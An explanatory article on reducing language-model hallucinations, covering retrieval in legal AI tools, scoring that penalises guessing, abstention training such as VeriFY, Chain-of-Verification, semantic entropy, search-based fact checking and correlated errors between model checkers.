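Switching to semantic search raised GPT-5's failure rate on the GDPR from 20.1% to 36.2%, but cut the rate of another model, Mixtral, on the civil code from 41.1% to 13.7%. A developer therefore has to test the search method and the model together, on the documents the system will use.

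GPT-5 with keyword search had been the best combination, but it lost its lead when a legal expert wrote 142 new questions. It failed on 22.5% of those about the GDPR and 33.8% of those about the civil code, while the older GPT-4 with semantic search failed on 4.2% and 8.5%. Das and colleagues conclude that the overall trends carried over, which is true of Llama's weak results but not of the top of the ranking. Across both sets of questions, the systems based on GPT-4 and GPT-5 failed between 4% and 36% of the time. Newer models may do better, but a buyer cannot infer a product's failure rate just from its use of retrieval.

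### What retrieval fixes and what it leaves

Retrieval is most useful when the model never learned a fact or learned a version that has since changed. One Stanford question relied on a Supreme Court case about a filing deadline, but Congress had since amended the law. Lexis+ AI explained the mistake and cited the current section. In the Vals AI test, ChatGPT beat the legal products on source quality only for questions that needed the latest information, probably because it could search the open web.

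Magesh and colleagues identified the likely causes of the remaining errors by comparing the hallucinated answers with the lists of retrieved documents. The columns add up to more than 100% because some answers had more than one cause.

| Likely cause, as a share of hallucinated answers | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The search missed the relevant sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
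| The source did not apply, for example because a court had overruled it | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| The model reasoned wrongly or misread the text | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| The model accepted the user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

Better search would have helped Lexis+ AI more than Westlaw. Reasoning errors contributed to 61% of Westlaw's hallucinations, or about 20% of all its answers, and often occurred when the retrieved documents seemed relevant. Checking the finished answer against its sources, as DoorDash does in customer support, is better suited to these errors.

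False premises also remain a problem in some systems, despite the good Stanford results. In the test by Das and colleagues, failure rates on the expert's false-premise questions ranged from 6.5% to 54.8%. One question from their main set asked how the GDPR requires companies to submit assessments to a public registry. The GDPR contains no such requirement, but many systems answered as if it did.

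Demir tested how six language models respond when the right source is missing. The models had to choose which of several short statements of a court's ruling fitted a citation. In 1,670 of 5,314 items, Demir replaced the correct statement with a similar one from another case and added the option "none of these". The models still chose a wrong statement in 38–86% of those items, although the instructions allowed them to decline. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash made this mistake least often. All six ran at low reasoning settings or without reasoning, so stronger configurations might do better.

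Jev, a model that returns a probability for each option instead of writing text, chose a wrong answer for only 30% of the items with no correct answer. But it also declined 26% of the items with a correct answer, compared with fewer than 8% for each of the six language models. Suppose a law firm checks 1,000 citations and the right source is missing for 100 of them. Jev would pick a wrong source for about 30 of the 100, and Gemini for about 38. Jev would also needlessly decline about 236 of the other 900, and Gemini fewer than 72. A law firm might accept the extra work, since a wrong citation can end up in front of a judge, but a shop would probably not want a chatbot that declines a quarter of the questions it could answer.

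## Training a model to decline: OpenAI's abstention results

When a search finds nothing useful, a chatbot should decline to answer, but the language models in Demir's legal test often picked a wrong statement instead. Developers can train a model to decline more often. However, in the research paper behind OpenAI's 2025 post on hallucination, Adam Kalai and three colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage developers from doing so.

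### Why guessing pays

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and zero for a wrong answer or "I don't know." If a model has a chance p of being right, guessing earns p points on average and declining earns none, so guessing never lowers the expected score. Even a random guess at a stranger's birthday, which is right one time in 365, scores higher on average than declining to answer.

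The paper describes two hypothetical models with the same knowledge. Model A indicates when it is unsure and never fabricates, while model B guesses whenever it is unsure. B gets the higher score, so a developer who uses such scores to choose between versions of a model will keep choosing the one that guesses.

Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular tests, including GPQA (science questions), SWE-bench (software repairs) and Humanity's Last Exam. Nine give no credit for declining to answer. The tenth, WildBench, uses a model to grade answers from 1 to 10, and its instructions suggest that "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer containing a fabrication.

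Retrieval does not remove the incentive, because a model can still gain by guessing when its search fails. Adding a few hallucination tests would not help much either, according to the paper, unless the tests that developers compete on also change.

The paper's argument is about incentives. It proves that guessing is the best strategy under such scoring, but it does not measure how strongly test scores influence what developers train. OpenAI also concedes in its post that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations.

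### A penalty for wrong answers

The proposed remedy is to subtract points for errors, as some school exams do. Each question would come with an instruction to answer only if the model is more than t confident. A right answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. A model with a chance p of being right can then expect

expected score = p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

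Answering is worthwhile only if this is above zero. Multiplying by (1 − t) gives p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p − t. So the model should answer only when p is greater than t.

When the threshold t is 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. The paper's figure of 2 is a slip. A model with a 60% chance of being right would average 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points by answering, so it should decline. At 80% it would average 0.2 points, so it should answer. The penalty is 1 point at t = 0.5 and 9 points at t = 0.9. At t = 0 there is no penalty, as in the usual scoring.

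A shop could use its costs to decide how confident its chatbot must be before answering. Suppose a right answer saves the furniture shop £4 compared with passing the question to an employee, and a wrong one costs £12 in refunds and complaints. A wrong answer loses three times what a right one saves, so the chatbot should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right.

Test designers cannot know how much a wrong answer matters to each user. OpenAI's paper therefore suggests stating the confidence threshold in the question, even if the number is somewhat arbitrary, so that a model can adjust to it. If the designer keeps the threshold hidden, a model that guesses more often will outscore a cautious one only when the penalty for wrong answers is small, so neither is better in general.

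### Similar accuracy, very different error rates

SimpleQA, OpenAI's test of short factual questions, sorts responses into correct, incorrect and not attempted, so readers can see how often a model guesses. OpenAI published the first three rows below for two of its smaller models, and the other rows are calculated from those.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
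| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Declined | 52% | 1% |
| Right, as a share of answers given | 46% | 24% |
| Points per 100 questions, penalty 1 | −4 | −51 |
| Points per 100 questions, penalty 3 | −56 | −201 |

o4-mini would rank first on a leaderboard that counts only right answers, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers as the other model. A penalty of 0.05 points per wrong answer would reverse the order.

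Out of 100 questions, o4-mini declined 51 fewer than gpt-5-thinking-mini and gave two more right answers and 49 more wrong ones. If the models differed only in how often they declined, about 4% of those 51 extra answers would have been right. But they are different models, and the table does not show how much of the gap comes from training to abstain.

The newer model still answered too often. More than half of the answers it gave were wrong, and with a one-point penalty for each wrong answer, it would have scored higher by declining every question.

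OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* suggested that longer reasoning might help models decline. In the first results, o1-preview and o1-mini, which spend more time reasoning, declined more questions than GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. But o4-mini, also a reasoning model, hardly ever declined, so reasoning alone is clearly not enough.

### Training a model to check its own draft

The simplest way to train a model to abstain is to ask it many questions with known answers, then train it to say "I don't know" to the ones it got wrong. This method, called knowledge probing, greatly reduces errors, but the model also starts to decline questions it used to answer correctly.

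In *Do I Really Know?*, Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026) tried to make the refusals more selective. Their method, VeriFY, trains a model on written examples of self-checking, which they built from a large set of trivia questions.

1. The model drafts an answer, "Sydney".
2. A larger model writes a probing question about the same fact, such as "In which city does Australia's parliament sit?"
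3. The first model answers the probing question without seeing its draft, and writes "Canberra".
4. It answers the original question again, this time with the probing question and its answer in view, and writes "Canberra".
5. A judge model compares the draft with the second answer. If they are consistent, the example ends with the answer. If they conflict, it ends with an abstention.

In this example the outcome is an abstention even though the second answer was right. VeriFY uses the conflict only as a sign of uncertainty and does not try to correct the draft. After training, the model writes the whole check itself before a short final reply. (Chain-of-Verification, a separate method, asks verification questions at answering time without any special training.)

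Ordinary training on this example would have a bad side effect. The training loss adds up −log p for every token, so including the draft would make "Sydney" a more likely answer. VeriFY leaves the false stages out of the sum:

loss = −Σ log p(token | everything before it), summed only over stages without a fabrication

"Sydney" remains in the text that the model reads, so the model learns to flag a conflict after a wrong draft without learning to write the wrong draft. The researchers call this minimal masking. A stricter version, span masking, trains the model only on what comes after the last false stage. If the second answer is also wrong, the model learns only from the judgement and the abstention.

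Altinisik and colleagues tested eight open-weight models with 2 to 12 billion parameters. The table gives their results for Google's Gemma-2-9B on trivia questions and the two penalty scores calculated from those results. In repeated sampling, which needs no training, the model answers the same question several times and declines if its answers disagree.

| Gemma-2-9B | Right | Wrong | Declined | Points per 100, penalty 1 | Points per 100, penalty 3 |
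|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 77.0% | 22.0% | 0.9% | 55 | 11 |
| Knowledge probing | 64.3% | 6.9% | 28.8% | 57 | 44 |
| Repeated sampling | 74.0% | 11.3% | 14.6% | 63 | 40 |
| VeriFY, no masking | 70.5% | 6.6% | 22.9% | 64 | 51 |
| VeriFY, span masking | 74.7% | 10.0% | 15.3% | 65 | 45 |

VeriFY with span masking cut wrong answers by more than half and lowered right answers by 2.3 points, while knowledge probing lowered right answers by 12.7 points. Across the eight models, span masking reduced wrong answers on these questions by 34–76% and right answers by 1.1–6.0 points. The paper's abstract gives a lower range for the reduction in wrong answers, 9.7–53.3%.

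Whether masking is worth using depends on the penalty. The researchers rank the methods by a score that balances the share of given answers that are right against the share of the original model's right answers that the trained model keeps. The masked versions score best. With a penalty of 3, however, the unmasked version of Gemma-2-9B does better because it declines more. For the larger Gemma-3-12B, span masking does best at the same penalty, so a developer would have to test both masked and unmasked versions.

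Repeated sampling performed nearly as well as VeriFY on Gemma-2-9B, but it requires the model to answer every question several times. On a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B, it reduced the share of correct answers from 55.5% to 14.8%.

VeriFY misses mistakes that a model makes consistently. If a model answers "Sydney" to every version of the question, the draft and the second answer agree. The researchers removed such examples from the training data because the signals conflicted.

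The benefit also shrinks on unfamiliar questions. On HotpotQA, a test not used in training, the original Gemma-2-9B was right in 44.2% of the answers it gave. VeriFY with minimal masking raised this to 56.0%. Knowledge probing raised it to 64.9%, but declined more than half of the questions that the original model had answered correctly.

Developers cannot simply reuse one model's examples for another, either. When the researchers trained models on examples from a different model family, those models still answered almost every question. That makes sense, because an example of declining is useful only if the model being trained doesn't know the answer. VeriFY's results also cover only short factual questions, which are simpler than questions about a returns policy with exceptions.

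### Unnecessary refusals

A prompt can also make a model decline too much. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) used 50 questions to test an instruction to abstain. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini stopped answering the questions they should have declined, but they also declined 10% of those they could have answered. At that rate, the furniture shop's chatbot would needlessly decline 950 of 9,500 answerable questions a month. The test was small, so the real figure could be quite different.

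Instead of giving a firm answer or refusing, a chatbot can hedge, leave out doubtful details or ask a question, as OpenAI's paper mentions. For example, the shop's chatbot could ask whether the sofa came from the clearance range before quoting a deadline. The paper's scoring has no separate category for such replies, and it treats all errors as equally serious.

### When confidence does not match accuracy

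A threshold works only if the model's confidence is well calibrated, meaning that answers with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. If a model is 90% confident in answers that are right only 60% of the time, it will still give them under a 75% threshold and lose an average of 0.6 points each time.

Models tend to be well calibrated after their initial training on text, because a systematic mismatch between confidence and accuracy would leave the training loss higher than necessary. However, a calibrated model at this stage has to make errors. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, OpenAI's paper predicts that the model will get at least 20% of birthday questions wrong. The share of facts that appear once is a standard estimate of how much is missing from the text altogether, and the model can only guess at the missing facts.

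Later training can break this link. The paper points out that a system with a fixed list of answers, which says "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate. Later training can also make calibration worse. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning, the stage that rewards preferred answers, and less so afterwards.

Newer models still have this problem. In July 2026, Anthropic reported "a surprising number of cases" in which its model Claude Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure about. More training might fix this, since the model already has some signal of its uncertainty.

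Common misconceptions are harder to deal with. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that a wrong answer need not be a guess. A model that has learned a popular myth from its training text may repeat it with high confidence, and no threshold will stop it. The chatbot then needs a correct document or a separate check. The paper also notes that some answers marked wrong in these tests are valid but missing from the answer key, so measured error rates can be too high.

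### Error and abstention rates in late 2026

AA-Omniscience has 6,000 expert-level questions, according to *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards* (2026), and its net score subtracts wrong answers from right ones. Each wrong answer therefore loses one point, so answering raises a model's expected score only when the answer is more than 50% likely to be right. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that only four of 40 models scored above zero when the test appeared in November 2025.

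The table shows results for three leading models since then. The shares of wrong and declined answers are approximate because they are calculated from the published accuracy and net scores. The December figures come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which left out questions that had become too easy.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly answered | Wrong, as a share of all responses that were not right |
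|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, December 2026 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% |

Wrong answers fell by two thirds in eight months, even though the last test was harder. Most of the drop came from higher accuracy, since the share of questions without a full answer rose by only about three points. When Fable 5.2 does not answer correctly, it still gives a wrong answer more than half the time.

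Google's Gemini 4 Carbon takes the opposite approach. Its hallucination rate on this test was 4.2%, the lowest of any model that got at least 45% of the questions right (Voss, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*). It therefore gave wrong answers to at most 2.3% of all questions. But its net score was not among the top three, which implies that it declined or only partly answered at least about a third of the questions.

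With a penalty of one point per wrong answer, Fable 5.2 scores higher than Gemini 4 Carbon. With a penalty of nine points, Fable would score about −29 per 100 questions, while Gemini would score at least 24. A hospital might therefore prefer Gemini, and a quiz app might prefer Fable.

In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest hallucination rate on the older version of *AA-Omniscience*, at 1%. It is a very small model and probably declined almost every question. OpenAI's post explains that declining is easy for a small model because, for example, one that knows no Māori can simply decline a question in Māori, while a model that knows a little has to judge whether it knows enough to answer.

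A newer version of a model may decline less often than the one before it. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 when asked factual questions without access to sources. It gave more right and more wrong answers, and its net score was slightly lower.

The scoring reform that OpenAI's paper called for has made limited progress. GPQA, MMLU-Pro and Humanity's Last Exam, three of the nine tests that gave no credit for declining, were still on Artificial Analysis' list in some form in December 2026. But Artificial Analysis' version of a legal test from Harvey, which makes AI software for lawyers, now gives no credit for work that contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every other requirement.

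OpenAI's reporting has been hard to interpret. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, found that the launch post for GPT-6 Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, compared with 12.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Within hours the figures changed to 2% and 9.4%, and by the next day they had changed back. OpenAI said results normally vary by a few percentage points between runs. Astra's 4.2% comes from an internal OpenAI test, so it is not comparable with Gemini's. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Forlini that the model's technical documentation barely describes the test and omits even the number of questions.

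## Checking a draft claim by claim: Chain-of-Verification

A shop that rents its model cannot retrain it to abstain, but it can check each draft before the customer reads it. *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method in which the model checks its own draft by turning the claims into questions and answering them. In the paper's best result, the method removed about half of the unsupported statements from short biographies, but more than a quarter of the remaining statements were still unsupported. It also needed many more calls to the model.

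### One list question in four steps

The same model carries out every step, using a different prompt each time and no documents or search engine. In one of the paper's examples, ChatGPT gave a wrong answer to "Name some politicians who were born in NY, New York".

1. Draft: the model writes a list that starts with Hillary Clinton, Donald Trump and Michael Bloomberg.
2. Plan: the model reads the question and the draft, and writes questions that test the claims, such as "Where was Hillary Clinton born?"
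3. Answer: the model answers these questions without seeing the draft. It gives Chicago for Clinton, Queens in New York City for Trump and Boston for Bloomberg.
4. Revise: the model reads the draft again alongside the new answers and rewrites the list, which now starts with Trump and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez.

The result depends on the planned questions. If none of them covers Clinton's birthplace, she will probably stay on the list. The questions also test only what the draft contains, so they do not reveal which New York politicians it left out.

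### Why the draft has to be hidden

If a model's context includes a list of people born in New York with Clinton's name on it, the model is more likely to answer "New York" when asked where she was born. That answer repeats the original mistake but appears to confirm it.

Dhuliawala and colleagues compared several versions of the method. In the joint version, the model writes the questions and answers them in a single prompt, with the draft in view. In the two-step version, it answers all the questions in a new prompt without the draft. In the factored version, it answers each question in a separate prompt, so the answers cannot influence one another either. For biographies, they also tried a factored version in which the model explicitly compares each answer with the draft before revising it.

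The Chain-of-Verification experiments used Llama 65B, an open model from Meta, and compared each version of the method with the same model's unchecked drafts. The model wrote the lists in answer to 56 questions about people of a given profession born in a given city.

| Llama 65B | Right names per list | Wrong names per list | Share of names right | Share of biography facts supported | Facts per biography |
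|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 0.59 | 2.95 | 17% | 55.9% | 16.6 |
| Joint | 0.41 | 0.98 | 29% | 60.8% | 12.8 |
| Two-step | 0.38 | 0.68 | 36% | not tested | not tested |
| Factored | 0.38 | 0.79 | 32% | 63.7% | 11.7 |
| Factored, with comparison | not tested | not tested | not tested | 71.4% | 12.3 |

Hiding the draft reduced the average number of wrong names per list from 0.98 to 0.68 and removed almost no right ones. Separating the questions from one another mattered less. The factored version did slightly worse than the two-step version on these lists and slightly better on a harder set of 55 lists.

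The form of the question also affects accuracy. Only about 17% of the names on Llama's lists were right, yet it answered about 70% of the individual verification questions correctly. Texts about people usually name the person first and then the birthplace, so a question that starts from the person is probably easier than one that starts from the city. Still, with about 30% of the answers wrong, the check will sometimes delete a correct name or confirm a false one.

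Open questions worked better than yes/no questions. On the harder lists, 22% of names were right after open questions, compared with 19% after yes/no ones. A yes/no question such as "Was Hillary Clinton born in New York?" repeats the false claim in the prompt, and the researchers noticed that ChatGPT tended to agree with such questions whether or not the claim was true.

### What the check removed

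The two-step version removed 77% of the wrong names but also 36% of the right ones, a loss Dhuliawala and colleagues call "relatively small". If we treat these net changes as a recall and a false alarm rate, the check suits a task where five out of six names are wrong. But a support chatbot is usually right. If 900 of every 1,000 answers were right, a 36% false alarm rate would block 324 of them.

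The results were better for biographies. Multiplying the table's columns gives about 9.3 supported and 7.3 unsupported facts per biography before the check, and 8.8 supported and 3.5 unsupported after the best version of it. On 418 short questions with several answers each, the factored version even added correct answers. The share of the model's answers that were right rose from 40% to 50%, and the share of expected answers it gave rose from 38% to 46%.

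With its best check, Llama also scored higher on biographies than PerplexityAI, which scored 61.6% and could search the web. PerplexityAI remained better on very rare facts, where Llama had little to draw on. Telling a model to think step by step did not help. On the lists, it lowered the share of correct names from 12% to 8% for Llama 2, a newer model trained to follow instructions.

These figures are old, and the tests were small. Llama 65B had no training in following instructions, and an automatic grader scored the biographies. The baseline also used far less computation than Chain-of-Verification, so the comparison does not show whether another method using the same computation would have worked as well. A developer should not expect gains of the same size from a 2026 model. The reason for hiding the draft still applies, though, and Altinisik and colleagues built the same precaution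 into VeriFY's training examples.

### Asking again and measuring disagreement

Repeated sampling, which served as a comparison for VeriFY, can also check a draft. The model's answers to the same question should agree if it has learned the fact and vary if it is guessing.

Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, had GPT-3 write 238 passages about people and other topics from Wikipedia, then sampled 20 more versions of each. A model checked whether each of the 20 versions supported each sentence of the original passage. A sentence's hallucination score was the share of versions that did not support it.

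These scores had a correlation of 0.78 with human ratings of whole passages. Using four extra versions instead of 20 lowered the correlation only slightly, to 0.76, so a few versions gave most of the benefit. Comparing the sentences with the first paragraph of the real Wikipedia article raised the correlation to 0.86. A shop with a correct returns page should therefore check answers against that page before it pays for repeated samples. GPT-3 was also unusually unreliable in this test, with inaccuracies in 73% of its sentences.

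Comparing wording directly would produce false alarms, because "30 days" and "thirty days" look different and mean the same. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, therefore group answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each logically implies the other. The method then calculates the entropy of the groups, where P(c) is the probability of group c:

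semantic entropy = −Σ P(c) ln P(c)

A simple version treats the share of answers in each group as that group's probability. Suppose the furniture shop's chatbot answers the sofa question ten times, and six answers mean 30 days, three mean 14 days and one means 60 days. The entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.90. Ten answers with the same meaning would give 0, and ten different meanings would give 2.30. The shop can choose a limit and withhold the answer when the entropy is above it.

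Farquhar and colleagues tested this on 30 combinations of models and question sets. Their score was the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer looks more uncertain than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy calculated from the wording.

Neither method detects a mistake that the model repeats every time. If the shop's limit is 14 days and all ten answers are 30 days, the entropy is 0. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and aim to detect only arbitrary errors, which they call confabulations.

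Repeated errors are common. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) sampled 15 extra answers for each wrong one. When the answers varied, semantic entropy scored between 0.82 and 0.92 across four models and two question sets. When all 15 repeated the error, the scores were between 0.36 and 0.54. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many repeated errors, or slightly more. Repeated sampling may therefore catch a smaller share of mistakes as models grow.

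*The Detectability Gap* (Darshan, A and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a model that said three times that Masahito Noto, a footballer, played baseball. Repeated wrong answers like this made up 59–77% of the hallucinations of two common open models, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, depending on the question set. The study probably overstates their share, because it counted a question as hallucinated only if all three sampled answers were wrong. That rule excludes cases where the model gives both right and wrong answers, which are the easiest to detect by sampling.

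### Searching for evidence on each claim

A web search can expose a mistake that the model repeats every time. SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator that Wei and colleagues published in 2024, uses web searches to grade long answers. As *ElementCheck* (2026) describes it, a language model splits the answer into individual facts, runs searches for each, and judges whether the results support it. SAFE then combines the verdicts into a score for the whole answer.

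Chain-of-Verification, as first tested, checks claims against what the model has learned, and SAFE checks them against search results, so neither would help with the furniture shop's delivery charges if they appear only in an internal document. A search can also return a popular myth, or an old page with last year's prices. *ElementCheck* lists several successors to SAFE, including VeriScore, which sets aside statements that nobody could verify. *Confirmation bias* (2025) adapted SAFE to medical and legal cases and likewise had the model extract a limited number of facts that a search engine could confirm, leaving the rest of the answer unchecked.

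Splitting an answer into claims also removes context. "It lasts 30 days" is unclear on its own, so some newer methods rewrite each claim to make it complete. But true claims can still mislead together. A search for evidence would support the Lexis+ AI answer about *Byrd v. State*, which described the Missouri law correctly but omitted that the court had struck it down.

| Method | What it compares the draft with | Errors it tends to miss |
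|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-Verification | The model's separate answers about each claim | False beliefs that the model repeats, and claims the plan skips |
| SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy | Other answers from the same model | Mistakes that appear in every sample |
| SAFE | Web search results | Errors that the web shares or does not cover, and misleading omissions |

### Verification pipelines in 2026

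Recent systems combine these methods. *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations through Domain-Grounded Tiered Retrieval* (Haque, Mehdi and colleagues, March 2026) describes a pipeline in which a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, first answers from memory, splits its answer into claims and rates its confidence in them. If the rating is high enough, the user receives that answer. Otherwise the system searches trusted sources for the subject, discards irrelevant documents, writes a new answer and checks its claims against the remaining documents. If that fails, it repeats the process with a general web search, and if nothing passes, it returns an apology instead of an answer.

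Gemma 3 27B, acting as a judge, compared the pipeline's answers with Llama's ordinary answers. It rated the pipeline's answer better in 62.3% of 586 valid comparisons and the ordinary answer better in 11%, with the rest tied. The advantage was largest for questions about who held a position at a certain time, where the pipeline's answer was rated better in 83.7% of comparisons. That figure excludes 64 of the 150 questions because the system had used up its search quota. Counting them as ties, as the study does elsewhere, lowers the figure to 48%.

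The experiment's main weakness is that its baseline was a small model without search, so the results cannot separate the value of checking claims from that of retrieval. A comparison with the same search and no checks would have shown what verification added. The results also measure which answer another model preferred, and a preferred answer can still be wrong. In the pipeline's factual answers, 14% to 33% of claims lacked support in the retrieved documents even after the check. Haque and colleagues attribute the highest figure partly to mismatched units and dates in short numerical answers.

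The pipeline also accepted false premises. When asked about Lionel Messi winning a second World Cup, it found reports of his 2022 victory and wrongly confirmed a second. The researchers recommend checking the question's premise before searching. The shortcut at the start is another risk because it can let a confident mistake skip the search.

*Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Joseph, 2026) combines Chain-of-Verification with retrieval for engineering work. The paper comes from an August 2025 conference and appeared online in September 2026. The system drafts an answer from retrieved standards and design files, writes a question for each claim, and answers it from the documents. If its confidence in an answer is low, it retrieves more documents and tries again. It then flags any remaining unverified claims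 for the user.

The design is sensible, but its main results are hard to trust. Joseph reports factual scores of 55.9 for Chain-of-Verification, 60.8 for retrieval and 71.4 for the combination. Dhuliawala and colleagues had published the same three values in 2023 for biographies by Llama 65B, as the scores of the unchecked draft, the joint version and the best factored version. Different models answering engineering questions would be very unlikely to reproduce all three. Joseph does not explain the match, so the headline improvement of 28% should not count as evidence that the combination works. Five mechanical engineers also rated a sample of 100 answers for accuracy, giving the combined system 4.6 out of 5 and Chain-of-Verification 3.8. That comparison leaves out retrieval on its own, so it cannot show whether the verification step helped.

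*FineVerify* (2026) uses fairer baselines, including a majority vote among several answers, which also takes extra computation. Its method is for search agents, models that run many searches to answer one hard question, and verifies their candidate answers through smaller questions. This was more accurate than the majority vote and took modestly more computation. The results depend on how the system treats doubtful evidence. With GPT-5-mini, accuracy on one test was 61.0% when a middling verdict received half a point and 50.5% when it received as much as a clear pass.

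### What a second checker adds

Suppose a chatbot writes 1,000 drafts, of which 100 are wrong. A checker with a recall of 80% and a false alarm rate of 5% catches 80 of the wrong drafts and blocks 45 of the 900 right ones. Customers receive 875 answers, of which 20 (2.3%) are wrong, compared with 10% without the checker.

How much a second checker with the same rates helps depends on whether its mistakes are independent of the first's. If they are, it catches 16 of the remaining 20 wrong answers but also blocks another 43 right ones, so 4 of the 816 answers sent, about 0.5%, are wrong. If it misses the same errors as the first, all 20 still get through.

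Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the cases in between. If the two checkers miss shares m₁ and m₂ of the wrong answers, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then

share that both miss = m₁m₂ + ρ √(m₁(1 − m₁) · m₂(1 − m₂))

With both shares at 0.2, this becomes 0.04 + 0.16ρ. The table assumes that the two checkers' false alarms are independent throughout.

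| Checks on 1,000 drafts | Wrong answers sent | Right answers blocked | Wrong, as a share of answers sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One checker | 20 | 45 | 2.3% |
| Two, independent misses (ρ = 0) | 4 | 88 | 0.5% |
| Two, partly shared misses (ρ = 0.25) | 8 | 88 | 1.0% |
| Two, identical misses (ρ = 1) | 20 | 88 | 2.4% |

In the last row, the extra checker slightly raises the error rate because it removes only right answers. The value of 0.25 is the average that Gorbett and colleagues found when pairs of open-weight models judged the same claims. At that value, twice as many wrong answers reach customers as with independent checkers.

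Using a second checker from another developer, a common precaution, helped little in this study. In one set-up, the correlation fell from 0.36 for models of the same family to 0.26 for models of different families, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. In another set-up, that share rose slightly. It ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs. Chatbot developers would do better to test each pair on their own questions and give more weight to accuracy than to the supplier.

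Researchers can count some of the errors two models share without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues gave both models a claim and its opposite, such as "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and the same sentence with "larger". If both models accept both sentences, they share an error. This count is a minimum because it misses cases where both models accept the false sentence and reject the true one, which look the same as cases where both are right.

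A single checker is also less reliable if it resembles the model that writes the drafts, because the two can make the same errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. A checker that catches 80% of one chatbot's mistakes may therefore catch fewer of another's.

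Tan and colleagues got a more hopeful result. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made only 9.6% of the errors that Qwen2.5-14B repeated in every sample. The two findings are compatible because Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models got wrong, while Tan and colleagues started from one model's errors and included questions that the other, much larger model got right. A stronger checker can catch many repeated mistakes, but when it is also wrong, its answer is likely to match the draft's.

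Correlated errors also limit large panels of model judges. A panel of n judges with an average error correlation of ρ is worth about n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent votes. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 judge configurations to check product data and measured a correlation of 0.36, which makes them worth about 2.6 votes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimated about two votes for nine judges. The *SynthAVE* panel still beat each of its members, but in the other study the best single judge matched or beat the panel on all three datasets. A shop should therefore test its best single judge before paying for a panel.

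Even a different type of model may not make independent errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with Jev, the model from Demir's legal test that returns probabilities instead of text. Both types tended to make the same mistakes when grading work against written criteria, and using one after the other gained little.

### Whether a model can check itself

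*Trusting the Tool* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that researchers disagree about self-correction. A model's own feedback improves results on some tasks, but without outside information, models generally fail to correct their reasoning and can make it worse.

Chain-of-Verification shows that self-checking can succeed when a model has learned a fact but fails to use it. Llama had learned where many politicians were born but did not use that information when it wrote a list, though it gave the birthplaces when asked separately. Asking again cannot supply the right answer if the training data never contained the birthplace or contained a wrong one. Dhuliawala and colleagues accept this limit and suggest adding retrieval when the model answers its verification questions.

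Using the same model to write and check an answer may matter less when the check only compares texts, because judging whether a passage supports a sentence does not depend on the model having learned the fact. In the SelfCheckGPT experiment with four extra versions of each passage, GPT-3's checks of its own passages correlated at 0.73 with human ratings, and ChatGPT's checks of the same passages correlated at 0.76.

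A second model does help with repeated errors. Tan and colleagues trained a small detector on the internal signals of Llama 3.1 8B, and it scored 0.73 on repeated errors in science questions when its training examples came from a trivia set. Adding signals from a second model raised the score to 0.83. This requires access to both models' internals, which a company that uses its model through an ordinary API doesn't have.

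### Delay and cost

The most thorough version of Chain-of-Verification uses one model call for the draft, one for the plan, one to answer each question, one to compare each answer with the draft, and one for the revision. That is 2n + 3 calls for n questions, or 23 for ten questions. A developer can answer all the questions in parallel, and then run all the comparisons in parallel, but the five stages must still run in order, and the customer cannot read the answer until the last one finishes.

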